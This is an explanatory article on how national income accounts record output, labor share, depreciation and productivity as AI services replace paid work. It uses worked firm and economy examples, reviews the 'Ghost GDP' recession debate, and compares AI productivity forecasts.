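# How national accounts would register an economy where AI capital replaces labor income

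## How national accounts record output and income

National accounts are statistics on what an economy produces in a quarter or a year, who earns the income from that production, and how people, firms and governments spend it. Their best-known total is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the goods, services and structures that the economy produces in that period. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), part of the Commerce Department, compiles the US accounts, which are called the national income and product accounts.

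The U.S. national accounts date from the Great Depression. Officials then had only scattered and sometimes conflicting figures, according to BEA's *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021), and the Commerce Department commissioned the economist Simon Kuznets to estimate the nation's income. The Senate received his group's first estimates in 1934. Income figures were not enough for war planning, so annual estimates of spending followed in 1942, and by 1947 income and spending were combined in one double-entry system.

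Most countries follow a common standard, the System of National Accounts (SNA), which sets the concepts, definitions and accounting rules. The UN Economic and Social Council adopted the sixth and latest version, the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025*, on 10 June 2025 in a resolution of the same name. The new version keeps the theoretical framework of the 2008 version and adds rules for newer parts of the economy, including AI, which becomes a distinct type of software, as Coyle and Poquiz note in *Making AI Count* (2025). Drafts of the new text also replace "compensation of employees" with "remuneration of employees" and "consumption of fixed capital" with "depreciation", so American and international tables will use different names for the same items.

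### The account of one firm

Take a fictional firm that prepares tax returns for households. It has eight employees, owns its office, computers and software, and sells 10,000 returns a year at $100 each. Its account for the year, in thousands of dollars, looks like this:

| Line | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales | 1,000 |
| minus intermediate purchases | 200 |
| = value added | 800 |
| minus compensation of employees | 560 |
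| minus taxes on production | 20 |
| = gross operating surplus | 220 |
| minus depreciation | 100 |
| = net operating surplus | 120 |

Intermediate purchases are goods and services the firm buys from other producers and uses up in production, such as electricity, phone service and advertising. Sales minus these purchases give value added, the firm's own contribution to output. Without the subtraction, the electricity would count twice, once in the power company's sales and again in the price of a tax return. BEA puts the 2012 gross output of all US industries, which includes this double counting, at $29.2 trillion, compared with GDP of $16.3 trillion.

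Compensation of employees covers wages and salaries, plus what the employer pays into pensions, insurance and social insurance. Taxes on production include the property tax on the office but not income taxes. Gross operating surplus is whatever remains of value added after subtracting these two items, and it includes several kinds of income.

Net operating surplus is also not the same as profit, because the firm still has to pay interest on loans and rent on land out of it. The United Nations' *Earned income accounts*, the draft chapter on income in the new standard, explains that a firm that borrows and a firm that uses its owners' money should show the same surplus from the same production. The owners' money has a cost too, since they could have lent it to someone else. The normal return is the income that capital must earn, after depreciation, to keep investors willing to supply it. If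 the normal return is 70 for the tax firm, then 50 of its net operating surplus of 120 is pure profit, the income left after paying labor, depreciation and a normal return, but the account does not show either amount separately.

Depreciation is the value of capital that a firm uses up in a year through wear, ordinary obsolescence and accidental damage. National accountants value it at current prices, while business accountants commonly use the original purchase price.

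Suppose the firm also spent 90 on new computers during the year. The table omits this spending because computers are fixed assets, meaning produced assets used in production for more than a year. Buying them counts as investment, so it does not reduce value added in the year of purchase. The accounts record the cost gradually, as depreciation. Fixed assets include structures, equipment and intellectual property products. BEA expanded what it counts as investment to include software in 1999 and research and development in 2013.

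Suppose that computers and software account for 60 of the firm's depreciation when it owns them, and that it instead rents the same equipment for 80. The rental is an intermediate purchase, so purchases rise to 280 and value added falls to 720, although the staff do the same work for the same pay. Compensation rises from 70 to 78 percent of the firm's value added. The other 80 is now recorded as value added of the company that owns the equipment, and if that company buys nothing from other producers, the two firms' value added still totals 800. This rule matters for AI because firms often pay for AI services by subscription or by use, and Coyle and Poquiz treat such services as intermediate inputs of the firms that buy them.

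A person who prepares tax returns alone, without incorporating, pays no wages. What remains of that person's value added after production taxes pays for both the work and the computer, and the accounts cannot separate the two. The SNA calls this remainder mixed income. The tax firm has none because it is a company. According to the United Nations' draft, pay for work may make up most of mixed income in many cases. The American accounts include mixed income in operating surplus, and BEA shows it later, after subtracting depreciation, as proprietors' income.

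### Why three totals should agree

BEA describes three ways of reaching GDP. One can add up value added over all producers, with an adjustment for some taxes and subsidies. One can add up spending by final users, which gives

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports,

where investment includes goods that producers have made and not yet sold. Or one can add up the incomes and other costs that arise in production:

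GDP = compensation + gross operating surplus and mixed income + taxes on production and imports − subsidies.

The tax firm example shows why the three totals must match. Suppose the firm's suppliers are domestic and buy nothing from other firms. Their value added is then 200 and the tax firm's is 800, for a total of 1,000, which equals what households spent on tax returns. Incomes also total 1,000, because the tax firm's 800 went to its staff, its owners and the government, and the suppliers' 200 went to their staff, their owners and the government. If the maker of the tax firm's new computers is also domestic and buys nothing from other firms, the computers add 90 to each total, as investment, as value added at the maker and as income there.

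Two features of the bookkeeping guarantee the result. A sale between producers is output for the seller and a cost for the buyer, so it cancels in the total. Operating surplus is a remainder, so all value added is counted as somebody's income. If the firm's suppliers had been foreign, the 200 would have been subtracted as imports, leaving 800 for the tax returns by every method.

In practice the totals differ because statisticians estimate them from different sources. BEA calls the income total gross domestic income (GDI) and publishes the gap between it and GDP as the "statistical discrepancy". It considers the spending data generally more reliable, but it also publishes the average of GDP and GDI because several studies found the average a better guide to growth in a given period. Only the income side shows the split between workers and owners, so anyone studying that split has to rely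 on the weaker sources.

All three totals exclude some things that people would call production or income. Apart from housing and paid domestic staff, the SNA leaves out services that a household produces for itself, partly because they have little effect on the rest of the economy and partly because they have no market price. GDP therefore includes tax preparation that a family pays a firm to do, but not the same work done by the family itself. The totals also exclude capital gains. If an AI company's shares double in price, its shareholders are richer, but national income does not change. National income does include the company's profit from current production, whether the company pays it out or keeps it.

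### Net, national and real

GDP is gross, meaning it includes output that only replaces capital used up during the year. Net domestic product (NDP) is GDP minus depreciation. For the tax firm, net value added is 700. The draft chapter on production in the UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts 2025 full chapters* (2024) states that value added "ought to be measured net" because depreciation is a cost of production. Gross figures dominate because depreciation is hard to estimate and users have long worked with them. The United Nations' *Introduction*, a draft of the new standard's opening chapter, calls NDP conceptually superior and encourages countries to publish it beside GDP. The new standard's NDP also subtracts the depletion of natural resources, which BEA's measure does not.

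The difference between gross and net figures could become large if short-lived machines replace workers. Suppose the tax firm's payroll falls by 140 and its depreciation rises by 140, because it now owns equipment that soon goes out of date. Value added is still 800. Gross operating surplus rises from 220 to 360, so the owners appear to have gained what the workers lost, but net operating surplus stays at 120. Net value added falls from 700 to 560.

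GDP measures production within a country's borders, regardless of who receives the income. Gross national income (GNI) is the income of the country's residents. It equals GDP plus what residents earn from abroad, minus what non-residents earn from the domestic economy. If 50 of the tax firm's surplus belongs to shareholders in another country, the firm still contributes 800 to GDP but only 750 to GNI. Subtracting depreciation from GNI gives what BEA calls national income.

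All these amounts are nominal, meaning they are in the prices of the year in question. Real output removes price changes. If the tax firm cuts its fee from $100 to $90 and again prepares 10,000 returns, its nominal sales fall to $900,000, while its real sales, in the earlier year's prices, stay at $1,000,000. The price index used to convert nominal sales to real sales is called the deflator. BEA counts an improvement in quality as a larger quantity, so a better tax return at the same fee counts as more real output, provided the price index captures the improvement. Headline growth rates are for real GDP. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), for example, reports that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second.

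Incomes must also be adjusted for inflation, and the choice of price index is less obvious. BEA deflates GDI with the GDP price index, which tracks the prices of what the country produces. A wage's purchasing power depends on the prices of what households consume, which BEA tracks with a different index.

### Labor's share and productivity

The labor share is the part of income or value added that pays for work. For the tax firm, it is 70 percent of gross value added (560 out of 800) and 80 percent of net value added. Both figures are correct and differ only because of the definition used.

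Labor productivity is real output per hour of work, and total hours worked is the preferred measure of labor input in the United Nations' draft. If the firm's eight employees work a total of 16,000 hours a year, they produce $50 of value added an hour and receive $35 of it. Labor productivity can rise simply because each worker has more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to allow for that by measuring output per unit of labor and capital combined, so it rises only when output grows faster than the two together. The Bureau of Labor Statistics produces the American productivity figures, partly from BEA's GDP estimates.

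### Resource saving and labor-cost arbitrage

AI then takes over some of the example firm's paid work. A year later, sales and intermediate purchases are unchanged, but compensation has fallen from 560 to 420 and gross operating surplus has risen from 220 to 360. The labor share has therefore fallen from 70 to 52.5 percent.

The firm may need only 12,000 hours to prepare the same returns and still pay $35 an hour. That frees 4,000 hours of work, so the economy can have the tax returns plus whatever those hours produce elsewhere. Alternatively, AI may have done very little, but the threat of it has persuaded the staff to accept $26.25 an hour for the same 16,000 hours. The income lines are identical in both cases, but in the second the economy has gained no capacity and income has only moved from employees to owners.

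These outcomes are called resource saving and labor-cost arbitrage, and a single firm's gain can easily include both. Resource saving is the fall in the labor and capital needed for the same output, valued at unchanged wages and capital costs. Holding wages fixed keeps a pay cut from counting as a saving. Capital is included because saving 4,000 hours brings little net gain if the replacement equipment uses nearly as much in chips, power and other people's work. Labor-cost arbitrage is profit from replacing workers with a cheaper substitute, or paying them less, with little or no resource saving. The tax firm would make this kind of profit if an AI service cost as much to run as the staff it replaced, but its provider sold it at a loss to win customers.

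National accounts have no line for either. Both definitions are this reference's own and do not appear in the SNA or BEA's handbook. Even purchases of AI are hard to see. BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) report in *Measuring AI’s direct contribution to US GDP* that the tables tracing products through American industries have no product category for AI alone. Coyle and Poquiz doubt that such tables would reveal a change in production methods even if they had one. They argue that tables like these would have shown more steam engines and more cotton during the Industrial Revolution, but that seeing the factory system would have required counting factories and urban textile workers.

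For the tax firm, the equivalent is a count of hours worked. Value added per hour rises from $50 to about $67 if the staff work fewer hours, and stays at $50 if they work the same hours for less pay. The SNA provides for such evidence in tables of hours worked and capital services, presented alongside the income accounts. Capital services are what an asset contributes to production in a year, measured as its depreciation plus a return.

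## Tracing replaced workers through the accounts

One firm's account cannot show what happens at the company that sells it AI, so the next example covers a whole economy, with no foreign trade, taxes or self-employed people. A single firm sells consumer goods to households for 1,000 a year. It buys nothing from other firms, so its value added and GDP are both 1,000. The firm pays 100 clerks 6 each, or 600 in all. The other 400 is gross operating surplus, which consists of depreciation of 100, a normal return of 200 and pure profit of 100.

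In case A, the firm replaces 50 clerks with an AI service, which it buys from a domestic company for 200. The AI company hires two of the former clerks as engineers and pays them a total of 20. Of the remaining 180, 120 covers the year's depreciation of its equipment, 40 is the normal return its investors need, and 20 is pure profit. The AI service is an intermediate purchase, so the firm's value added drops to 800. The AI company adds the other 200, so GDP is still 1,000. The firm pays 300 in wages and keeps a surplus of 500. Together, the two companies pay 320 in compensation and have a surplus of 680.

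In Case B, the AI service does the same work but needs far more equipment, and it costs the firm 295. The AI company again pays its engineers 20, but depreciation is 210, the normal return is 60 and pure profit is only 5. The firm saves 300 in wages and spends 295 on the service, so it still gains 5 by switching.

Case C involves no AI. The firm keeps all 100 clerks and cuts their pay from 6 to 3.2, so the payroll again comes to 320.

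| | Before | Case A: AI, large saving | Case B: AI, small saving | Case C: pay cut, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Compensation | 600 | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| Gross operating surplus | 400 | 680 | 680 | 680 |
| – depreciation | 100 | 220 | 310 | 100 |
| – normal return | 200 | 240 | 260 | 200 |
| – pure profit | 100 | 220 | 110 | 380 |
| Labor share of GDP | 60% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
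| NDP | 900 | 780 | 690 | 900 |
| People employed | 100 | 52 | 52 | 100 |
| Output per worker | 10 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 10 |

Some artificial assumptions keep the cases comparable. Output stays at 1,000 and prices do not change. In cases A and B, the 48 people who lose their jobs and do not become engineers stay idle all year. The AI company already owns its equipment when the year begins, and nobody replaces worn-out capital, so households consume the whole 1,000. Replacing equipment would mean producing more, probably with some of the idle people, and GDP would differ between cases.

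As with the tax firm, GDP and its division between pay and surplus are not enough to tell the cases apart. Employment figures distinguish the pay cut in case C, where 100 people still have jobs. Depreciation distinguishes the two AI cases from each other. Pure profit would distinguish all three, but the accounts do not report it.

NDP can mislead when read alone. It is 900 after the pay cut, which adds nothing to what the economy can produce, but only 780 in case A, where a cheap service has freed 48 people. The 780 is net of depreciation on the AI equipment, and the freed people add nothing to it until someone hires them. Output per worker can also mislead, because it nearly doubles in both AI cases even though the service in case B uses almost as much labor and capital as it saves.

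### When customers get the saving

Owners keep the whole gain in case A, but competition could force them to give it up. Suppose the AI company has to sell its service at cost, for 180, and the firm cuts its prices until its pure profit is back at 100. The firm then needs 300 for wages, 180 for the AI service and 400 for its own surplus, so it sells the same goods for 880.

Nominal GDP falls to 880. Real GDP does not change, because households get the same goods and the deflator falls by 12 percent. Price pass-through, the share of a cost change that reaches customers, is complete here. If the AI company kept charging 200 and only the firm gave up its extra profit, GDP would be 900.

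With full pass-through, compensation of 320 is 36 percent of GDP instead of 32 percent. A clerk who still earns 6 can buy goods that used to cost about 6.8. The idle clerks benefit only if they have other income to spend.

Falling prices do not prove that AI has saved resources. With full pass-through, GDP in case B would fall only to 990, because the service costs 290 to provide. Prices would fall most in case C, which involves no AI, because the firm would pass the entire pay cut of 280 on to its customers. GDP would then fall to 720.

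### When the displaced clerks find work

This variant of case A keeps the old prices, but all 48 idle people find jobs paying 4 each. The new jobs need no equipment and earn their employers no profit, so the new value added of 192 all goes to pay. GDP rises to 1,192, compensation to 512 and the labor share to 43 percent. Output per worker is 11.9, above the original 10 but far below the 19.2 when the 48 people stayed idle.

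NDP is now 972, up from 900 at the start, although the 48 people earn a third less than they did as clerks and the labor share is 17 points lower. The same new jobs in case B would bring NDP to only 882, so the country would have less net output than before it adopted AI, even with everyone back at work. To get NDP back to 900, each new job has to produce 2.5 in case A and about 4.4 in case B, where the automation is wasteful.

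### A bought service and an owned system

If the firm in case A owned the AI system and employed the two engineers itself, their pay, the depreciation, the normal return and the profit would move from the AI company's account to the firm's. GDP, total compensation and total surplus would not change.

As with the tax firm's rented computers, the figures for individual firms would be quite different. A firm that buys the service has value added of 800 and pays 37.5 percent of it to its staff, while the AI company pays its own staff 10 percent of its value added. A firm that owns the system has value added of 1,000 and a labor share of 32 percent. A researcher who compared only the firms that use AI could conclude that subscribers treat their workers better than owners do, even though both firms have automated the same jobs.

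Investment also appears in a different place, because buying the AI counts as the firm's own investment and subscribing to it never does. Highfill and colleagues note that the American tables mix AI with other software and with computer and data services, so a subscription would be hard to find in them. If the AI company were foreign, the 200 would be an import and would drop out of GDP.

### The "Ghost GDP" claim

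In Case A, clerks used to earn 600 of the 1,000 that the economy produced, and workers now earn 320. The case leaves open who buys the goods.

Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, a widely read essay published in February 2026, takes the form of an investment memo from June 2028. Citrini, a financial analysis firm, calls it a scenario, not a prediction. In the scenario, commentators use "Ghost GDP" to mean output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". A cluster of AI chips in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 Manhattan office workers, but machines buy no consumer goods. Displaced workers spend less, companies with weak sales buy more AI to protect their margins, and more layoffs follow. Labor's share of GDP drops from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent, and unemployment reaches 10.2 percent.

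All output is somebody's income, so this description of the accounts is wrong. The AI company in case A sells its service for 200, and the accounts record 20 as its engineers' pay and 180 as its surplus. Its machines spend nothing, but neither did the firm's older equipment, and in both cases the owners receive the income. The economist Albrecht (2026) made this objection within days in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*. He added that a falling labor share moves income to owners, who consume part of it and save the rest.

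Citrini Research's own story also departs from the phrase. GDP grows at first, but by the second quarter of 2027 real GDP has fallen for two quarters in a row. By then the lost spending has reduced output, and the accounts record this as they would any other recession.

The accounting identity cannot rule out such a recession. If the owners in case A do not spend all of their 680, and the firm ends the year with unsold goods worth 196, the three totals still agree at 1,000 because unsold goods count as investment. The next year the firm makes less and lays off more clerks, and the totals agree again at a lower level. Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), a reply from the trading firm, argues that demand cannot collapse while productivity surges and measured output rises. That is correct, but demand and output can fall together.

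### How weak spending could lower output

The clearest account of the mechanism comes from Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, who set out to learn which assumptions would make it work. In his simplest model, workers spend 90 cents of each additional dollar they earn and owners spend 20 cents, because owners already have most of what they want. There is also some baseline spending that does not depend on current income. Firms produce only what people buy, so

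output = baseline spending ÷ (1 − average share of additional income that people spend).

With a labor share of 60 percent, the average share is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Baseline spending of 38 then gives output of 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100. Imas then supposes that AI reduces the labor share to 5 percent and lowers prices by 30 percent. The average share falls to 0.235. Cheaper goods raise baseline spending only to about 40, because there is a limit to how much people want. Output falls by nearly half, to about 52, even though the economy could produce much more than before.

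The clerks' economy also starts with a labor share of 60 percent, so we can assume the same spending habits there. Each dollar moved from pay to surplus reduces spending by 70 cents, so moving 280 reduces it by 196, which is the source of the figure for unsold goods. If no other spending replaces this, each cut in production lowers incomes and spending further, until output has fallen from 1,000 to about 660. The result is the same in all three cases because it depends on who receives the income. An equal pay cut without any AI would reduce spending just as much.

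Even with full pass-through in case A, price cuts shrink the initial gap only from 196 to about 165 at the old prices, assuming that baseline spending still buys the same quantity of goods. Workers receive only about a third of all income, so most of the benefit of lower prices goes to people who save most of what they gain. Jobs for the displaced clerks would help more, since 48 people earning 4 each would spend about 173 of their 192, but employers would have to hire them while sales were weak.

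Investment is the obvious way to fill the gap, but Imas's simplest model leaves it out. When people save more, interest rates normally fall until firms borrow the savings and spend them on new capital. Imas found that output can still collapse if interest rates reach a floor. In his version with investment, firms initially invest 15 percent of output. After the labor share collapses, they would have to invest more than 50 percent to keep output at 100, and output instead drops to about 37.

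He thinks AI will "probably not" shrink the economy, because the labor share would have to fall very far for that to happen, people have always found new things to want, and governments would probably step in before output fell. But he expects weak demand to hold growth back.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms might keep replacing workers even to the point of ruining their own market. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole cost saving, but the worker's lost spending reduces sales for all firms in the market. Let *w* be the wage, *c* the cost of AI for the same work, λ the share of income that workers spend on the industry's goods, and η the share of lost pay that new jobs or benefits replace. Each layoff saves the firm *w* − *c* and costs the industry λ(1 − η)*w* in sales. If there are *N* equal firms, the firm bears 1/*N* of that loss.

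The illustrative values are *c*/*w* = 0.3, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.3. Replacing a worker who earns 100 then saves the firm 70 and costs the industry 35 in sales. With ten firms, only 3.5 of that loss falls on the firm that replaced the worker. When there are very many firms, they automate twice as many jobs as would maximize their joint profits.

This is a good reason to doubt that foresight alone would stop a spiral, but it does not show that real GDP would fall. The basic model fixes the quantity that each firm produces, so weaker demand lowers prices and profits but not the volume of goods. It also includes the assumption that owners spend nothing in the industry, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the distortion remains when they relax it.

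### What critics and defenders said

Albrecht's main answer to the question of missing demand was investment. He pointed out that the largest cloud companies in the scenario create huge demand for goods and services by spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centers. That may still not be enough. At the spending rates Imas assumed, a 10-point fall in the labor share removes spending worth about 7 percent of GDP. The data center spending comes to $600 billion to $800 billion a year, and Citadel Securities equated $650 billion with 2 percent of GDP. Other investment, owners' consumption or government deficits would have to supply the rest. They might well do so, since Imas chose the figure of 20 cents spent per dollar of owners' income as an illustration, but the identity does not guarantee it.

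The critics' other main argument was about prices. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman accepted that people who lose from AI will cut their spending, but he expected lower prices to raise everyone else's real income and spending enough to make up for it. The exception would be if the losers had so much debt that they had to cut back more than the winners expanded, and he saw no evidence for this. Citrini Research does base its crisis on debt, with office workers unable to pay their mortgages and software companies defaulting on their loans. The disagreement is therefore partly about household and company balance sheets, which GDP and its income split don't measure.

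Citadel Securities argued that if many firms automate at once, their demand for computing power raises its price, and substitution stops wherever AI becomes more expensive than people. The firm in case B, for example, would keep its clerks if the price of the service rose from 295 to anything above 300. According to Citadel Securities, a lasting fall in demand would require faster adoption, the replacement of nearly all labor, unlimited computing power, very little new investment and no response from governments. These conditions seem stricter than an ordinary recession requires, since one can begin with a much smaller drop in spending, but they reasonably describe what a permanent one would take.

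Much of the dispute concerned the displaced workers. Citrini Research describes a product manager on $180,000 who ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and it expects many such people to push down pay in the jobs they move into. Albrecht replied with the principle of comparative advantage, by which people keep the work where their disadvantage is smallest. If AI is 100 times better than people at coding but only 10 times better at care, then for every hour of human care it replaces, it gives up coding that would take a person 10 hours. More gets produced if care is left to people. He granted that wages in such work may fall. The principle therefore implies that the clerks will find some job, but not that it will pay 4, let alone 6.

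The decline of farm employment gives some reassurance that displaced workers will eventually find other work, but less that they will find it quickly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, reports that the market strategist Tom Lee likes to make this comparison. Farming once provided 30 to 40 percent of jobs and now provides 2 to 5 percent, and the economy found other uses for the labor. That change took generations, whereas Citrini Research allows two years.

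In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economics writer Noah Smith complained that without an explicit model, nobody can tell why the scenario's economy crashes. He could think of two "vaguely plausible" ways an AI boom could end in a crash, but considered neither very likely.

Few writers defended the whole scenario. Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026) comes closest to a partial defense. It calls the argument about distribution the strongest part of the essay, because household demand does weaken if owners receive most of the gains and wages stagnate. It also reports the economist Guy Berger's reply that saved labor costs become profits, lower prices, investment or taxes. On this view the gains always circulate, and the important question is whether they circulate in ways that sustain ordinary households' spending. The former labor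 secretary Reich (2026) raised the same worry about demand in July in *Who’s Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, writing that people who work on AI have no answer when he asks who will buy its products once it has destroyed millions of jobs.

Estimates of the effect so far are tiny. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) compares the spending that AI removes and adds for each dollar of AI rents, which are the income AI brings its owners. Workers exposed to AI lose 2.5 cents, and gains to shareholders and other workers offset about 2.1 cents of that. If AI rents were 5 percent of GDP, the remaining gap would be 0.0178 percent of GDP, and under slightly different assumptions it becomes a surplus. But the calculation starts from a loss to workers of only 2.5 cents per dollar, whereas in case A they lose a full dollar for every dollar that owners gain.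 The estimate is therefore of little use for an economy that has replaced much of its payroll.

The American economy had not reached that point in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found small and mixed effects on the labor market, and AI was adding to total spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) ran the Federal Reserve's large economic model with and without the boom. Data center construction alone had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, a modest amount because the country imports most of the equipment. Construction and the rise in share prices, which leads shareholders to spend more, had together raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman warned that much of this growth could disappear if the stock market gains did.

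## Testing whether fewer resources produce the same output

The "Ghost GDP" dispute was mostly about spending. To find out whether AI saves resources, economists look at production, using growth accounting. This method takes output growth, subtracts the part explained by added labor and capital, and counts the rest as growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

### Counting the inputs

One version of the method uses quantities:

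TFP growth = output growth − (labor's share × labor growth) − (capital's share × capital growth).

All the growth rates exclude price changes. Each input's growth is weighted by its share of income or cost, because a firm in a competitive market pays for each input roughly what that input adds to output. If labor's share is 60 percent, 1 percent more labor should raise output by about 0.6 percent. Statisticians count an hour of highly paid work as more labor than an hour of low-paid work, and they measure capital by the services it provides.

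BEA (2026) applies the formula in an account it compiles with the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Real value added in the United States grew by 2.33 percent a year from 1997 to 2024. Capital contributed 1.10 percentage points of this growth, labor contributed 0.58, and TFP accounted for the remaining 0.65.

In the clerks' economy, labor and capital cost 900 before AI: 600 in pay, 100 in depreciation and a normal return of 200. In case A they cost 780. Output and wage rates are unchanged, so the resource saving is 120, or 12 percent of GDP. In case B the cost falls only to 890, a saving of 1 percent, because 270 in additional capital costs replaces 280 in labor costs. Case C saves no resources. The recorded cost drops to 620 only because the wage fell. At the old wage of 6, the work of the 100 clerks would still cost 600 and the total would still be 900.

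The formula gives nearly the same answers. In case A, labor input falls by 47 percent and capital input rises by 53 percent. Labor accounts for two-thirds of costs and capital for one-third, so weighting the changes by these shares gives a TFP increase of about 13 percent. This is above 12 percent only because it is a percentage of the 900 in costs, while GDP also includes 100 of pure profit.

TFP also shows why output per worker is misleading in case B. Output per worker rises by 92 percent but TFP rises by only about 1 percent, so nearly all of the growth comes from the added capital.

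### Counting who gains

The other version of the method uses prices:

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth equals wage growth multiplied by labor's share, plus growth in the return per unit of capital multiplied by capital's share, minus growth in output prices.

If the same inputs produce more, somebody must receive the extra output. Workers get it as higher wages, owners as higher returns, or customers as lower prices.

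The two formulas agree because the accounts balance:

price × output = wage × labor + return × capital.

The left side grows at the rate of price growth plus output growth. On the right side, labor income grows at the rate of wage growth plus labor growth, and capital income grows at the rate of return growth plus capital growth. The right side as a whole grows at the weighted average of these two rates. Moving all the quantities to one side and all the prices to the other shows that the quantity formula equals the price formula. This holds only if "return" includes everything left after pay, including pure profit.

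With changes as large as those in the example, percentages leave small rounding gaps, but amounts of money match exactly:

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor saved, at old wages | 280 | 280 | 0 |
| minus extra capital used, at old costs | 160 | 270 | 0 |
| = resource saving | 120 | 10 | 0 |
| Workers' gain from changed wage rates | 0 | 0 | −280 |
| plus owners' gain in pure profit | 120 | 10 | 280 |
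| plus customers' gain from lower prices | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| = total gain | 120 | 10 | 0 |

Owners gain more than twice as much from the pay cut in case C as from the efficient AI service in case A. But in case C the clerks lose what the owners gain, so TFP does not change. If competition forced the firms in case A to pass on the whole saving, the 120 would move from the owners' line to the customers' line and the total would stay the same.

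In practice, economists often take wages and returns from sources outside the national accounts, and then the formulas can disagree. The best-known example is Singapore, whose economy grew by nearly 8 percent a year for two decades. Alwyn Young used quantities and found that TFP had fallen. *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?* (Hsieh 2002) used prices and found TFP growth more than 2 percentage points a year higher. The national accounts showed capital growing much faster than output while labor's share of income held steady or rose, so the return on capital should have dropped sharply, but Hsieh's measure of it stayed constant.

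Fernald and Neiman (2010), in *Growth Accounting with Misallocation*, traced the gap between the results from price data and those from the national accounts to subsidized capital for favored firms and to pure profit. Their estimate of technology growth was slightly negative, close to Young's. Separate price data are therefore a useful check on the accounts, but when the results differ, researchers still have to determine which data are wrong.

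### A shortcut from the cost of tasks

We can also calculate the saving in case A from the clerks' tasks alone. The work that AI took over used to cost 300, or 30 percent of GDP. The AI company does it with labor and capital that cost 180, which is 40 percent less, so the saving is 40 percent of 30 percent, or 12 percent of GDP. In case B the service costs 290, so the saving is 3.3 percent of the old cost and again 1 percent of GDP.

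This is simple arithmetic as long as nothing else changes. Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978, shows that the same shortcut works when firms and customers respond to the new costs by moving labor and capital to other uses. In an efficient economy, the last hour of work is worth about the same in every use, so moving a few hours adds almost nothing, and the direct saving is close to the whole gain.

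The theorem requires small changes and prices that reflect costs. A large change can make a task so cheap that people buy much more of it, and the gain then exceeds what the task's original share implies.

BEA adds up industries in a similar way, weighting each industry's TFP growth by its sales relative to GDP. Makers of computers and electronics accounted for about 1.5 percent of value added from 1997 to 2024, but they contributed more than a quarter of American TFP growth because their productivity rose so fast.

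The formula uses the saving in the cost of doing the task, which can differ from what the buyer saves. In case A, the firm pays 200 for a service that costs 180 to provide, so it records a saving of 33 percent when the cost of the task has fallen by 40 percent. If the AI company in case B sold its service at a loss, also for 200, the firm would again record a saving of 33 percent, but the economy would still save only 3.3 percent on the task. Surveys of firms that use AI therefore cannot separate resource saving from labor-cost arbitrage without information about the provider's costs.

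### Acemoglu's forecast

The economist Daron Acemoglu applied this shortcut to the whole American economy in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the published version, combines the fraction of tasks that AI affects with the average saving per task. A research center at his university lists the inputs in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. Tasks that AI could affect make up 20 percent of GDP, and firms can profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years. AI saves 27 percent of the labor cost, and labor accounts for 53.5 percent of the value added in such tasks. The result is

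0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066,

a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. The clerks' example did not need the last factor because the whole 300 was pay.

The forecast relies on the 27 percent average from the first experiments with call center workers and writers, from 2023 or earlier. Acemoglu considers such tasks unusually easy for AI and expects smaller savings on harder ones. His view had hardly changed when he spoke to Fortune in June 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports an estimate of about 0.55 percent over a decade, with about 5 percent of tasks profitably automated in the near term.

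*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the calculation omits the most important channels, above all AI's use in research, where more computing-intensive methods alone could double productivity growth. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, model research separately from the rest of production for this reason. They find that AI is already materially affecting official US productivity figures, whereas Carollo and colleagues judge the effect small so far. Acemoglu partly agrees with the criticism. He told Fortune that the real route to large gains is AI that lets people do things they could not do before, which an estimate of cost savings on existing tasks also omits.

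### What later estimates add

Economists who use much the same formula get very different results, depending on the numbers they put into it. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published a rival estimate in 2024. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, set out three scenarios up to 2030. The MIT Stone Center compares them:

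| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues: modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Portion where firms use it | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 (log) | 0.45 (log) | 0.80 (log) |
| Labor's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

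The last three columns give cost savings as logarithms, so 0.80 means that costs fall by about 55 percent. Each of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is at most three times Acemoglu's, but the differences multiply, so their gain is ten times as large.

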